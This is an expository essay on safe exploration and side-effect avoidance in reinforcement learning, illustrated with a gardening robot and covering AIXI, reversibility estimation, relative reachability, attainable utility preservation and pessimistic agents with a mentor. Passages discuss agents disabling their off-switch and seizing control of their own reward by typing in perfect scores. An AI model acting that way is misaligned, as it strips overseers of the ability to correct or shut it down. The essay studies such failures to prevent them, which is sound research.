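A Bayesian agent, which maximises expected value given its prior and what it has seen, does not have to try everything. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is a Bayesian agent with a *universal* prior, which gives every computable world some probability. No real computer could run it, but theorists use it as an ideal. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Lattimore and Hutter report that Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

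Cohen and colleagues give a small example of how that happens. An agent has a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and a doubtful one that gives 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent believes with probability 1/2 that the doubtful action will always give 0, and it assigns probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$. The probability that the doubtful action gives 1 from the beginning is therefore 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9.

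An agent that always plays safe gets a value of 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries the doubtful action once at step 0, stays with it if it pays, and otherwise plays safe from then on. With probability 0.25 it earns 1 forever. With probability 0.75 it earns nothing on that step and 1/2 on every later one, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The trial is therefore worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875,$$

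which beats 0.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent does explore early in its life.

Now suppose it tries the doubtful action at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action will never pay rises to 102/103, or about 99%. Even if we generously assume that the doubtful action would pay at once in all the remaining cases, another trial is worth at most

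$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. Playing safe teaches the agent nothing about the doubtful action, so its beliefs stay the same and it never tries again. By the same arithmetic, a trial can pay only if the agent gives the doubtful action a chance of more than 1 in 11, so a failure as early as step 8 would have been enough to stop it.

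If the doubtful action in fact starts giving reward at step 150, this agent will never find out and will receive half the reward it could from then on. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless call it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. That decision is easier to justify when a failed trial loses more than one step's reward. If a failure at step 0 meant receiving no reward ever again, the first trial would be worth only 0.25, and the agent would never try the action.

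Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, asked why researchers shouldn't simply build Bayesian agents. He was commenting on *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, a post in which a co-author of the paper introduced its result. The co-author replied that he could say little in general about how much a Bayesian agent will explore, because that depends on the prior. He added that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior.

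*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Leike and Hutter, shows how to construct such a prior from any computable policy. The prior gives very high probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives 0 reward forever once it deviates. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*, because fear of Hell, the state of permanent zero reward, keeps the agent to an arbitrary ideology. If the agent obeys, this world looks exactly like a normal one, so experience never weakens the agent's belief in it. As long as obeying brings a little reward, deviating never looks worthwhile.

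A robot with a dogmatic prior in favour of mowing would mow forever and leave the hedge alone. The owner would be very safe, but only because someone chose a prior that favours mowing. An equally rational robot with a dogmatic prior in favour of sawing would cut down everything in the garden, because it would expect something bad to happen if it stopped.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding an exploration component, such as Thompson sampling, to make up for AIXI's failure to become optimal under a bad prior. This would free the robot from its dogma. But if it also makes the robot asymptotically optimal, the curiosity theorem applies in any world without Heaven, and the robot will eventually test everything it can. The designer has to choose between accepting this and building a robot that may never discover its prior is wrong.

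### How far the results reach

A commenter on the same post objected that the theorem concerns agents that must do well in any possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter argued that people know this will not happen, so they can do well without exploring exhaustively. The author conceded that a good policy exists for the actual world, but replied that more realistic uncertainty still forces us either to forgo knowledge or to risk destroying ourselves.

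The objection does weaken the lemma, because the proof depends on an absurd world in which the third dose of bleach brings bliss. If a designer removes all such worlds from the class, an agent can be optimal in every remaining one without touching the bleach. But someone has to decide which worlds to remove. Although this is easy for the bleach, ruling out every world in which the owner would be happier without her hedge requires already knowing what she wants.

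Shah agreed with the paper that an agent which must never cause a disaster while exploring needs a mentor who already knows how to avoid one. But he thought that an agent with a model it trusts could still explore safely where it is unsure of the result but confident that nothing permanently bad will follow. For example, he often doesn't know whether he will like a dish, but he is quite sure that it won't poison him. Decades of eating let him be sure of that. A toddler lacks that experience, and another commenter pointed out that toddlers need protection from electrical sockets and traffic while they explore. Shah also knows that being poisoned is bad, whereas the robot doesn't know whether losing the hedge is bad.

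The agents in the curiosity theorem, unlike the robot, observe a reward after every step. Without that signal, even asymptotic optimality is impossible, including in environments with no traps. Suppose the robot can leave the garden lamp on or off each night, and nothing it ever observes depends on which the owner prefers. In one world she values light, so "on" is worth 1 and "off" is worth 0. In another, these values are reversed. The robot behaves identically in both worlds, so its expected rewards in the two add up to 1 each night, while the best policy for each world earns 1 every night. The robot's long-run average shortfall is therefore at least 1/2 in one of the two worlds, however many nights it experiments. Every action here is reversible, but the robot can't learn what the owner wants by trying everything, so it needs evidence from her.

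Even a source of evidence may not be enough to keep an agent safe. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that never observes rewards and learns only by asking a mentor. They cite a 2025 result that such an agent cannot reliably avoid catastrophe unless what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, an assumption they call *local generalization*. This holds even when the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough for standard learning theory to handle and no fully hostile opponent is choosing the situations. If hard pruning suited one hedge but killed an almost identical one beside it, the gardener's advice about the first would not help with the second. The robot would have to ask about every hedge.

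## Can an agent restrict itself to actions it can undo?

The robot could avoid asking about hedges by doing only what it can undo. It could mow, because grass grows back, and move the garden bench, because it can move the bench back, but it would never use the saw. To follow this rule, it needs to know facts about gardens, such as that a felled hedge stays felled, but it does not seem to need to know what the owner loves.

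People often learn by restricting themselves to actions they can undo. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice with a radio-controlled helicopter who spins up the blades until the helicopter barely leaves the ground, and puts it straight back down. For a long time, the novice flies low enough that the helicopter would land safely if someone cut the power. Skiers likewise avoid valleys with no lift out.

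### Exploring with a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel turn this habit into a condition on policies. The designer picks a home state $s_0$ and a safety level $\delta$. The agent may follow an exploring policy $\pi_o$ only if there is also a return policy $\pi_r$ that would bring it home with probability at least $\delta$ if someone recalled it at a random time $T$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{b}\;\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\!\left[\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\,\right] \;\geq\; \delta$$

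The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent reaches home and 0 if it never does, so the inner expectation is the agent's chance of getting home from $S_T$, its state when it is recalled. The middle expectation averages over the states the agent may have reached by then while exploring. The outer one averages over the agent's belief $b$ about how the world works, where $P$ is one candidate set of transition probabilities. Among the policies that satisfy the constraint, the agent picks the one with the highest total of reward and exploration bonus, much as R-MAX would.

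Moldovan and Abbeel tested the condition on grids in which every square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights only of squares next to those it has visited. Suppose a terraced garden works the same way, and the robot is on a terrace of height 3 beside a flower bed of height 1. It can drop into the bed but cannot climb straight back out. The only way home is a long loop that climbs through squares of heights 2, 3 and 4, crosses one square the robot has not yet seen, and ends on a terrace at the same height as the start.

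The robot can cross the unseen square if its height is 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the height is 1, the robot can enter the square but then has to climb two levels. If all five heights are equally likely, the robot has a 4/5 chance of getting home. A robot with $\delta = 0.8$ may therefore drop into the flower bed, while one with $\delta = 1$ must stay out until it has seen that square. One of Moldovan and Abbeel's grids has the same odds, and in it the agent with $\delta = 1$ stayed out even though the exploration bonuses were much higher on the other side.

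The formula requires a single return policy that works well across all the worlds the robot considers possible, because knowing that some way home exists is not enough. For example, a walled yard might have two doors, one leading home and the other into a cellar with no way out. If the robot has no idea which is which, it will choose the wrong door half the time, even though it knows one of them leads home.

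The robot also can't plan with its average belief. If it thinks a gate is equally likely to open on every push or on none, its average belief describes a gate that opens on half of all pushes. A robot that plans for this average gate expects to get through eventually if it keeps pushing, but its real chance is one half, however many times it pushes.

Checking the condition exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it in reasonable time for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, which makes the agent somewhat more cautious than necessary. In the grid with the 4/5 odds, for example, their method overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later presented an algorithm with similar guarantees that needs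 less computation. The algorithm starts from places known to be safe and expands outwards.

Caution can even help an agent explore. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km stretch of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. Without the return condition, it soon got stuck in a crater and reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, by 3,214 units. With $\delta = 0.98$, the reduction was 7,680, and with $\delta = 0.70$ it was 35,975. A rover that planned with its average belief did as badly as the one with no restriction.

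These figures don't determine which $\delta$ is right. A 30% risk of losing the rover is fine in simulation but would be a strange choice for a real rover. The designer has to weigh what the rover is worth against what it might discover, so $\delta$ already encodes a small part of the owner's values.

### Learning what cannot be undone

Unlike the Mars rover, which had a formula for which slopes it could climb, a gardening robot has no formula for what it can undo when it works around hedges, seedlings and wet cement. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) proposed that agents learn reversibility from experience, by learning the order in which things happen. If a robot's recordings show the garden gate open before it is shut about as often as the reverse, the robot can probably undo opening the gate. If they always show the hedge before the stumps, the robot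 probably can't undo whatever happened in between.

They start from a definition. The degree of reversibility of an action $a$ in state $s$ is the probability of seeing $s$ again after taking $a$, under whichever policy is best at getting back:

$$\varphi(s,a) = \sup_\pi\; p_\pi\big(s \in \{s_{t+1}, s_{t+2}, \dots\} \,\big|\, s_t = s,\, a_t = a\big)$$

Working out directly whether an action can be undone would mean searching through all possible policies. Grinsztajn and colleagues instead train a neural network on pairs of observations from the same run, a limited number of steps apart. Each pair is shuffled, and the network predicts which observation came first. This needs no human labels because the run already records the order. If the network is confident about the order, the agent treats the step from the earlier observation to the later one as irreversible.

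The paper also proves a link between this guess and the definition. Let $\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a)$ be the estimated probability that $s$ comes after the state to which $a$ leads, based on runs of the agent's policy $\pi$. Then

$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varphi_\pi(s,a),$$

where $\varphi_\pi$ is the probability of getting back under that same policy. So if the score is 0.05, the agent has at most a 10% chance of returning while it behaves as it does now. A high score, on the other hand, proves nothing.

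A low score also does not rule out that another policy could undo the action. The paper gives a bound for that case, but it is very weak when undoing the action takes many steps. If the agent takes every action with probability at least $\rho$, then $\bar\varphi_\pi$ is at least $\rho^K/2$ for any action that it could undo within $K$ steps. One position in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, takes at least 17 moves to restore. For an agent that chooses at random among four moves, $0.25^{17}/2$ is about 3 in 100 billion. The network would have to reliably estimate scores below that to rule out a 17-move return, so the case for the method rests mainly on experiments.

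In Cartpole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the usual reward and penalised the agent only for transitions that looked hard to reverse. It still learned to balance the pole for 200 steps, the maximum. They then extended the limit to 50,000 steps and had an agent act at random, using the network to reject any action that looked too hard to undo. This agent seemed able to keep the pole up indefinitely, though the network had learned from random runs that lasted only 20 steps on average. Two ordinary learning agents lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

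In Sokoban, a single push can make a level impossible to finish. With the reversibility penalty, an existing agent, IMPALA, did visibly better than without it and consistently solved all 1,000 test levels.

Both games make the method look somewhat better than it is, because almost everything irreversible in them is also bad. A fallen pole is a failure, and a box in the wrong corner usually ruins the level. Other tasks, such as weeding a garden, require irreversible actions.

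Learning from the order of events also has weaknesses. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) point out in *Learning to Undo* that the network's predictions can reflect the agent's habits rather than what is possible. If a robot always waters the roses before it opens the shed, the network may predict that the roses can't be watered once the shed is open. And because the network compares only observations that are close together in time, it can miss slow recoveries, such as a hard-pruned hedge that takes two summers to fill out.

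### Calling someone to put things back

A stuck agent could ask a person to free it. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, built agents that do this without constant supervision. The agent learns a classifier that estimates whether it could still return to where it began. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent asks for a reset. It also learns to avoid such states, because each one gives less reward than the worst outcome in the ordinary task.

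The classifier learns from a person, who says whether the agent could have got back from a given state. The person doesn't need to label every step, because once a run enters an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too. They only have to find the first irreversible state, by checking the middle of the run, then the middle of the half that contains it, and so on. A run of 100,000 steps takes about 17 questions. A simulated robot needed 80 resets and about 1,000 labels to learn to place a mug on a table. Another needed 124 resets and about 2,100 labels to learn to insert a peg.

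"Irreversible" here means that the agent can't fix the problem by itself, though a person may be able to, for example by picking the mug up off the floor. Xie and colleagues accept that exploration will inevitably lead to some irreversible states, and they let the agent act at random for a while after it calls for help so that it collects more examples of them. This makes sense for mugs, but a robot that had just felled a hedge might fell another during that time, and the owner couldn't put either of them back.

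Sorstkins and colleagues' method doesn't need a person. Their agent counts how often it has returned to each state within a set number of steps. When a move turns out much worse than the agent expected, a *rollback* returns it to its previous state. In CliffWalking, a small grid world with a cliff along one side, this cut the number of falls by more than 99.8%. They also found that the rollback is the most important part of the method. But the rollback works by changing the simulator's state, putting the agent back on the clifftop after it has fallen. An agent could use this kind of undo in some software, but not in a garden.

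Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, tested how these methods perform when nobody resets the environment. Their benchmark has eight simulated robotics settings that can each be adjusted from fully reversible to highly irreversible. A safe route to the goal exists at every level. In one setting, a robot arm moves objects near the edge of a table. As the margin shrank, the share of runs that ended with an object permanently out of reach rose from 0.10 to 0.95. For agents that got regular resets, the share stayed at zero.

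They then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects went over the edge as often as before, but the arm never lost one permanently. This is good evidence that irreversibility caused the failures, rather than the task becoming harder. In a simpler navigation setting, they compared a range of methods, including safe-learning algorithms and the rollback method of Sorstkins and colleagues. As irreversibility increased, more of the agents without resets ended up trapped.

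As in the curiosity theorem, small risks add up when an agent keeps taking them. An agent that takes a 1 in 10,000 risk at every step has a 37% chance of still being free after 10,000 steps and less than a 1% chance after 50,000. To have any chance of staying free forever, the agent must reduce its risk quickly enough that the total over all future steps is finite.

One method, MoReFree, did better. It plans using a learned model of the world, and its final policy crossed the danger zone fast enough to avoid capture, but it too fell into the trap while exploring. Shaik and Venkataraman also report that a learned safety shield can accurately predict which states are recoverable, but that it mostly saves the agent only where the agent can still steer away. So as of late 2026, agents can learn to recognise traps quite well, but they still tend to learn this by falling in, which doesn't help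 the first hedge.

Shaik and Venkataraman also found a gap in methods that learn from the order of events. Two photographs of a dropped object on the floor look the same in either order, as do two photographs of an object on the table. A network trained on order may detect the fall, but it can't identify from these photographs which object is out of reach.

### Which differences count?

This section has so far treated returning to the start as all or nothing, but no action can be undone exactly. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate the problem with a box that blocks an agent's path. The agent can push the box sideways or into a corner, where it will stay stuck. After a sideways push, the agent can push the box back but will then be on the other side of it. A test that checks only whether the agent can return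 to the exact starting state penalizes both moves equally, so it gives the agent no reason to choose the harmless sideways push.

Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how much an action reduces what the agent can still bring about. They subtract a penalty from the ordinary reward,

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'$ is a *baseline* state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure is *relative reachability*. In a world with $N$ possible states, the distance of an actual state $x$ from a baseline state $x'$ is

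$$d(x;\, x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; R(x';y) - R(x;y)\big)$$

$R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can reach state $y$ from state $x$. It is 1 if the agent is already in $y$, smaller the longer it takes to get there, and 0 if it can't get there. The formula calculates how much less reachable each possible state is from the actual state than from the baseline, counting any gain as zero, and averages the results.

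Suppose a robot works in a garden with a hedge, a flowerpot and a gate. The hedge is standing or felled, the pot is whole or broken, and the gate is open or shut, so there are eight possible states. For simplicity, this example ignores the time it takes to get from one state to another. From the original garden, the robot can reach all eight. If it breaks the pot, it can reach only the four with a broken pot, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. If it then fells the hedge, it can reach only two, and the penalty rises to 0.75. This is better than checking only whether the robot can still reach the original garden, because under that test a robot that had broken the pot would face no further penalty for felling the hedge.

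But felling the hedge and leaving the pot alone also gets a penalty of 0.5. The formula counts lost possibilities, so it gives a £3 flowerpot the same weight as a fifty-year-old hedge. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others. They suggest weighting each state and learning the weights from human feedback, but an agent that learns those weights is learning the owner's values.

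Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise the idea in a method called *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. In place of states to reach, AUP uses a set of stand-in goals, $R_1$ to $R_N$. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most that the agent could achieve by the standard of goal $R_i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

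$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose there are three stand-in goals, and the robot could score 10 on each if it first did nothing. Felling the hedge leaves one score at 10, lowers another to 4 and raises the last to 13. The changes of 6 and 3 add up to 9, which is 0.3 of the original total of 30. Multiplying 0.3 by the paper's default $\lambda$ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.2, which the robot loses from its reward for felling the hedge.

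Turner and colleagues penalise the robot for becoming better at something, as well as for becoming worse, to discourage it from disabling its off-switch. A penalty on losses alone would not do this, because an agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more by almost any standard than one that is about to be shut down. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also impede desirable changes, such as planting an orchard.

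Turner and colleagues compared the two methods in five small grid worlds:

| Grid world | What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
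| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The comparison is a little unfair to relative reachability, because Turner and colleagues used it with an older baseline. They expect it would pass all five with AUP's baseline and a penalty on gains as well as losses.

The agent's behavior depends heavily on the baseline it compares the world with. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a hungry customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. An agent with this baseline earned a reward for rescuing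 a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt to break, because it would have broken without the agent. Both problems disappeared when the agent compared each action with doing nothing at that one step, as in the AUP formula.

Surprisingly, the stand-in goals did not need to contain any information about what the designers wanted. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and although they used 30 by default, five were enough to prevent the side effect. They attribute this to the way goals tend to overlap. Spilt paint gets in the way of any goal that needs a clean floor, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

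This is about as close as any method comes to caution without values, but some values still enter through the description of the world. A random goal could depend on the crate only because the designers had included the crate's position in the state. If the robot's description of the garden has no entry for birds' nests, no random goal will involve nests, however many goals the robot generates. It is easy to include everything that matters in a grid with a handful of objects, but in a garden someone has to decide what matters.

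The tests by Krakovna and colleagues also used the designers' values to tune each penalty. They tried eight settings of $\beta$ for each one and kept the setting that scored best on a measure of what the designers wanted, which the agent never saw. That is a fair way to find out how well a penalty can work at its best, but nobody could tune a robot that way in a garden whose owner's wishes were still unknown.

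### What an open choice is worth

An agent that puts off an irreversible decision can use any information that arrives in the meantime. Economists call the value of this benefit the *option value* of waiting. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for the development of natural land. People can build on such land later, but can't easily turn it back into wilderness once they have.

In the earlier hedge example, suppose the robot is now 95% sure that the owner wants the hedge cut down. Cutting today is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and never cutting is worth 0. If those were the only choices, the robot should cut. But the owner will be home tomorrow and can tell the robot what she wants. Waiting for her is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, minus any loss from the delay. Before subtracting that loss, waiting is worth 5 more than cutting today. This difference is the option value of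 waiting, and it equals the expected loss that waiting avoids, 0.05 × 100.

Turner and colleagues reason similarly. They treat designing a reward function as a repeated game in which the designers give the agent a goal, see what it does, and correct the goal. A robot that has kept the hedge can still do well in the next round. AUP and relative reachability can therefore serve as rough substitutes for option value when the robot doesn't know how bad the loss would be, since both penalties can be computed without the figure of 100 used in the economist's calculation.

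Waiting has this value only if the robot will learn something. If the owner never comes home or answers the phone, a robot that keeps its options open will wait indefinitely.

### Objections and replies

Some robot has to fell something before any robot can learn from experience that felling is irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues' test in a small world called Turf shows this. Grass there turns brown when the agent steps on it, and a stone path leads to the goal. With the reversibility filter, the agent learned to reach the goal without spoiling any grass. But the network behind the filter had learned from an earlier agent that moved at random, and it could have learned about brown grass only because that agent had turned some grass brown.

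This objection has a fairly good answer, because whether an action can be undone is a question of fact. The manufacturer can plant a hedge for robots to cut down, and they can learn from the result without anyone having to mind the loss. A robot can also learn from simulators, from other robots' records, or from a distance, as the Mars rover did with height data from orbit. What it learns still has to apply in the new garden.

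Harms that leave no trace are harder to deal with. Suppose the robot traps a hedgehog under a bucket overnight and lets it go in the morning, frightened but unhurt. Everything is back where it was, so the return condition is met, and the penalties are about the same as if the bucket had covered a stone. The same problem applies to pain in general, which can be very bad while it lasts and then be over. The Damage test in the table does not cover such harms, because bumping into the person removes them from the grid, which is a lasting change.

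A designer could reply that the hedgehog's state has changed, because it now remembers the bucket. But the blackbird that watched remembers it too, and the bucket left a faint ring in the soil, so the designer would again have to decide which traces matter. Telling the robot that suffering is bad would be simpler, but then the robot would not have learned that value itself.

Doing nothing can be irreversible too. If the robot leaves newly planted saplings unwatered in a heatwave, they will die, and watering them later won't revive them. AUP doesn't penalize the robot for this, because it defines the penalty for doing nothing as zero. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee over the seats hardly counts as a side effect by comparison.

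They suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but admit that it is hard to define one that works for every task. A robot that tries to prevent every irreversible change will take the customer's sushi away to stop it from being eaten. If the robot instead ignores all changes it did not cause, it will let the saplings die. To avoid both mistakes, it has to know that people want the sushi to be eaten and the saplings to live.

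Some irreversible actions are worth taking. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A robot that refused to do anything irreversible would never make one, and it would never remove the hedge for an owner who had wanted it gone for years. Krakovna and colleagues therefore penalize irreversible actions instead of banning them, so that a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

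Someone then has to decide how large the penalty should be. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never reached the goal, while an agent with a small $\lambda$ caused side effects again. They propose starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) automates the choice for a related penalty by raising its weight after each reported harm and lowering it otherwise. This can keep the average rate of harm close to a chosen target, but someone has to recognise and report each harm, and raising the penalty after the owner reports the loss of her only hedge can't bring the hedge back.

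## Can pessimism keep an agent safe from harms nobody has defined?

Tuning a penalty requires someone to notice the harm, and the owner may notice only after the hedge is gone. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent for people who cannot list the harms in advance. The agent plans for the worst of the worlds it considers credible, so it tends not to cause any kind of event that has never happened before, harmful or not.

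### Planning for the worst credible world

The agent starts with a collection of *world-models*. Each one predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after any history and action. The agent gets a reward at every step, as if its owner were typing in a score, rather than only when the owner comes home. The agent gives every model a prior probability and updates that probability as evidence arrives.

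At each step $t$, the agent ranks the models by their current probability and keeps them from the top down until their total exceeds a threshold $\beta$, which the designer sets between 0 and 1. If $\mathcal{M}^\beta_t$ is the set it keeps, the agent follows the policy

$$\pi^\beta_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

For each policy, the agent finds the worst result across the models it has kept. It then picks the policy whose worst result is best. With a higher $\beta$, the agent keeps more models and so is more pessimistic.

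Suppose the robot has always pulled weeds by hand, and the owner has just put an unfamiliar weedkiller in the shed. The robot has three models of what the spray does, with these rewards per step:

| World-model | Probability | Spray | Pull by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The spray kills only weeds | 0.90 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The spray poisons the pond | 0.07 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The spray barely works | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

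An agent that maximised expected reward would spray the weedkiller, because spraying is worth about 0.91 on average. With $\beta = 0.85$, the pessimistic robot sprays too, because the first model alone has a probability of 0.90 and the robot considers no others. With $\beta = 0.95$, the robot also needs the second model, which brings the total probability to 0.97. The worst case for spraying is now 0 and the worst case for pulling by hand is 0.6, so the robot does not spray.

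### When the robot hands over to the gardener

A robot that only pulls weeds by hand learns nothing about the spray, so it could avoid the spray forever even if it is harmless, much like the Bayesian agent that stops exploring. Cohen and Hutter therefore give the robot a mentor, in this case the gardener. At each step, the robot randomly draws one world-model and one guess about the gardener's policy from its beliefs, and calculates how well the gardener would do in that world. The gardener chooses the action if the result exceeds the robot's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is 0.

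In the weedkiller example with $\beta = 0.95$, suppose the robot is sure that the gardener would spray at every step. The robot draws the first model 90% of the time, and in that model the gardener's value is 1, 0.4 more than the robot's. If the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, it is below 0.4 one time in five. The robot doesn't defer in the other two models, because the gardener would do worse than the robot there, so it defers with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Once the gardener has sprayed and the reward is 1, the robot can rule out the two more pessimistic models, and it starts spraying itself. But if the robot is sure that the gardener pulls weeds by hand, it never defers and never learns what reward spraying gives.

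Cohen and Hutter prove two results about performance, both with probability 1. The value of the pessimistic policy eventually reaches at least the mentor's:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\; V^{\pi^\beta}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^m}_\mu(h_{<t}) \;\geq\; 0,$$

where $\mu$ is the true world and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. And the probability of deferring goes to 0. Both results assume that the agent's models include the true world and that its guesses about the mentor include his actual policy. Neither puts a limit on how long this takes.

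This is again the forgiving comparison, in which a robot that has wrecked the garden only needs to do as well as the gardener would in the same wrecked garden. Showing that the robot won't wreck the garden in the first place requires a different theorem.

### Why new events stay out of reach

The theorem covers any event $E$ that a program could recognise from the agent's history and next action, within some limit on running time and memory. (Theorists call the problems that a program can solve within such a limit a *complexity class*.) Nobody has to write the program. With probability at least

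$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time at any point in its life. Either the mentor's action brings about the first occurrence, or $E$ never happens. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world, and $c_E$ is a positive constant that is usually smaller for events that are harder to describe.

The proof uses the same device as the Try Everything lemma. It constructs a world identical to the true one until the robot first gets weedkiller into the pond, after which every reward is 0. A program for this world needs only the true world's program and a check on the pond, so the agent's collection includes it, with $c_E$ times the true world's prior. Until weedkiller gets into the pond, the two worlds make the same predictions, so no evidence can lower the constructed world's probability relative to the true world's. The true world's probability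 is unlikely ever to fall very far, so if $\beta$ is high enough, the constructed world stays among the models that the agent keeps.

Any action that would poison the pond now has a worst case of 0. The robot picks an action with a better worst case or, if there isn't one, lets the gardener decide.

In the lemma, the imagined world gave a reward of 1 forever, so an agent that had to do well in every world had to try the bleach again. Here the imagined world gives no reward, so the agent avoids the bleach. The dogmatic prior similarly uses fear of Hell to keep an agent mowing. But the pessimistic agent fears whatever is new, and its fear fades once it has seen the mentor do the new thing and still collect a reward.

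Pessimism avoids the regress that starts when an agent has to weigh how bad a trial could be. The pessimistic agent treats every new kind of event as if it might end all reward, without estimating the harm. To do this, it needs only a record of what has already happened. It therefore treats a harmless new birdbath the same way as a poisoned pond.

Cohen and Hutter show that, as $\beta$ approaches 1, the agent becomes increasingly likely to go its whole life without doing anything the mentor would never do. They also show that, with high probability, a pessimistic agent expects no benefit from an event that has never happened. They hope this would stop it from seizing control of its own reward, for example by taking the owner's phone and typing in perfect scores, but they offer the argument as motivation and do not regard the matter as settled.

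### How much pessimism a harm requires

To choose $\beta$, a designer needs a rough idea of how complicated the harm is. Suppose the prior halves with each extra bit of program length, and the check on the pond takes only 10 bits, which is unrealistically short. Suppose also that the robot has watched the gardener long enough to give the true world a probability of one half. To keep the risk below 1%, $1-\beta$ can be at most 0.01 × 1/1,024 × 1/2, or about 5 in a million. For a 20-bit check, the limit is about 5 in a billion.

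A robot that pessimistic would also avoid most harmless novelties that are equally easy to describe. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent could still outperform a human mentor, because people often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real. That may be true of an agent that is 99% pessimistic, but the pond example required 99.9995% pessimism.

Too much pessimism can also defeat its own purpose. If the robot kept models in which every possible action led to zero reward, all its options would tie at 0 and it would have to ask the gardener about everything. Gaskett found in 2003 that always choosing the action with the best worst case did more harm than good in practice, according to Cohen and Hutter, who cite a survey by García and Fernández (2015). Gaskett proposed a milder rule, in which the agent assumes that at each future step it will, with some probability,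 take the worst action instead of the best. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the same trade-off for agents that learn from existing records. Pessimism makes these agents overestimate their options less often but underestimate them more, and a designer can adjust the balance.

### Bad precedents and unseen harms

The theorem protects only against events that have never happened before. If the old gardener used to tip engine oil into the stream, the theorem does not rule out the robot doing the same.

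The theorem also covers an event only if it would show up in the agent's history. Trimming a hedge with a hidden nest in it looks to the robot exactly like trimming one without. If the robot has trimmed hedges before, trimming this one is not unprecedented in the theorem's sense.

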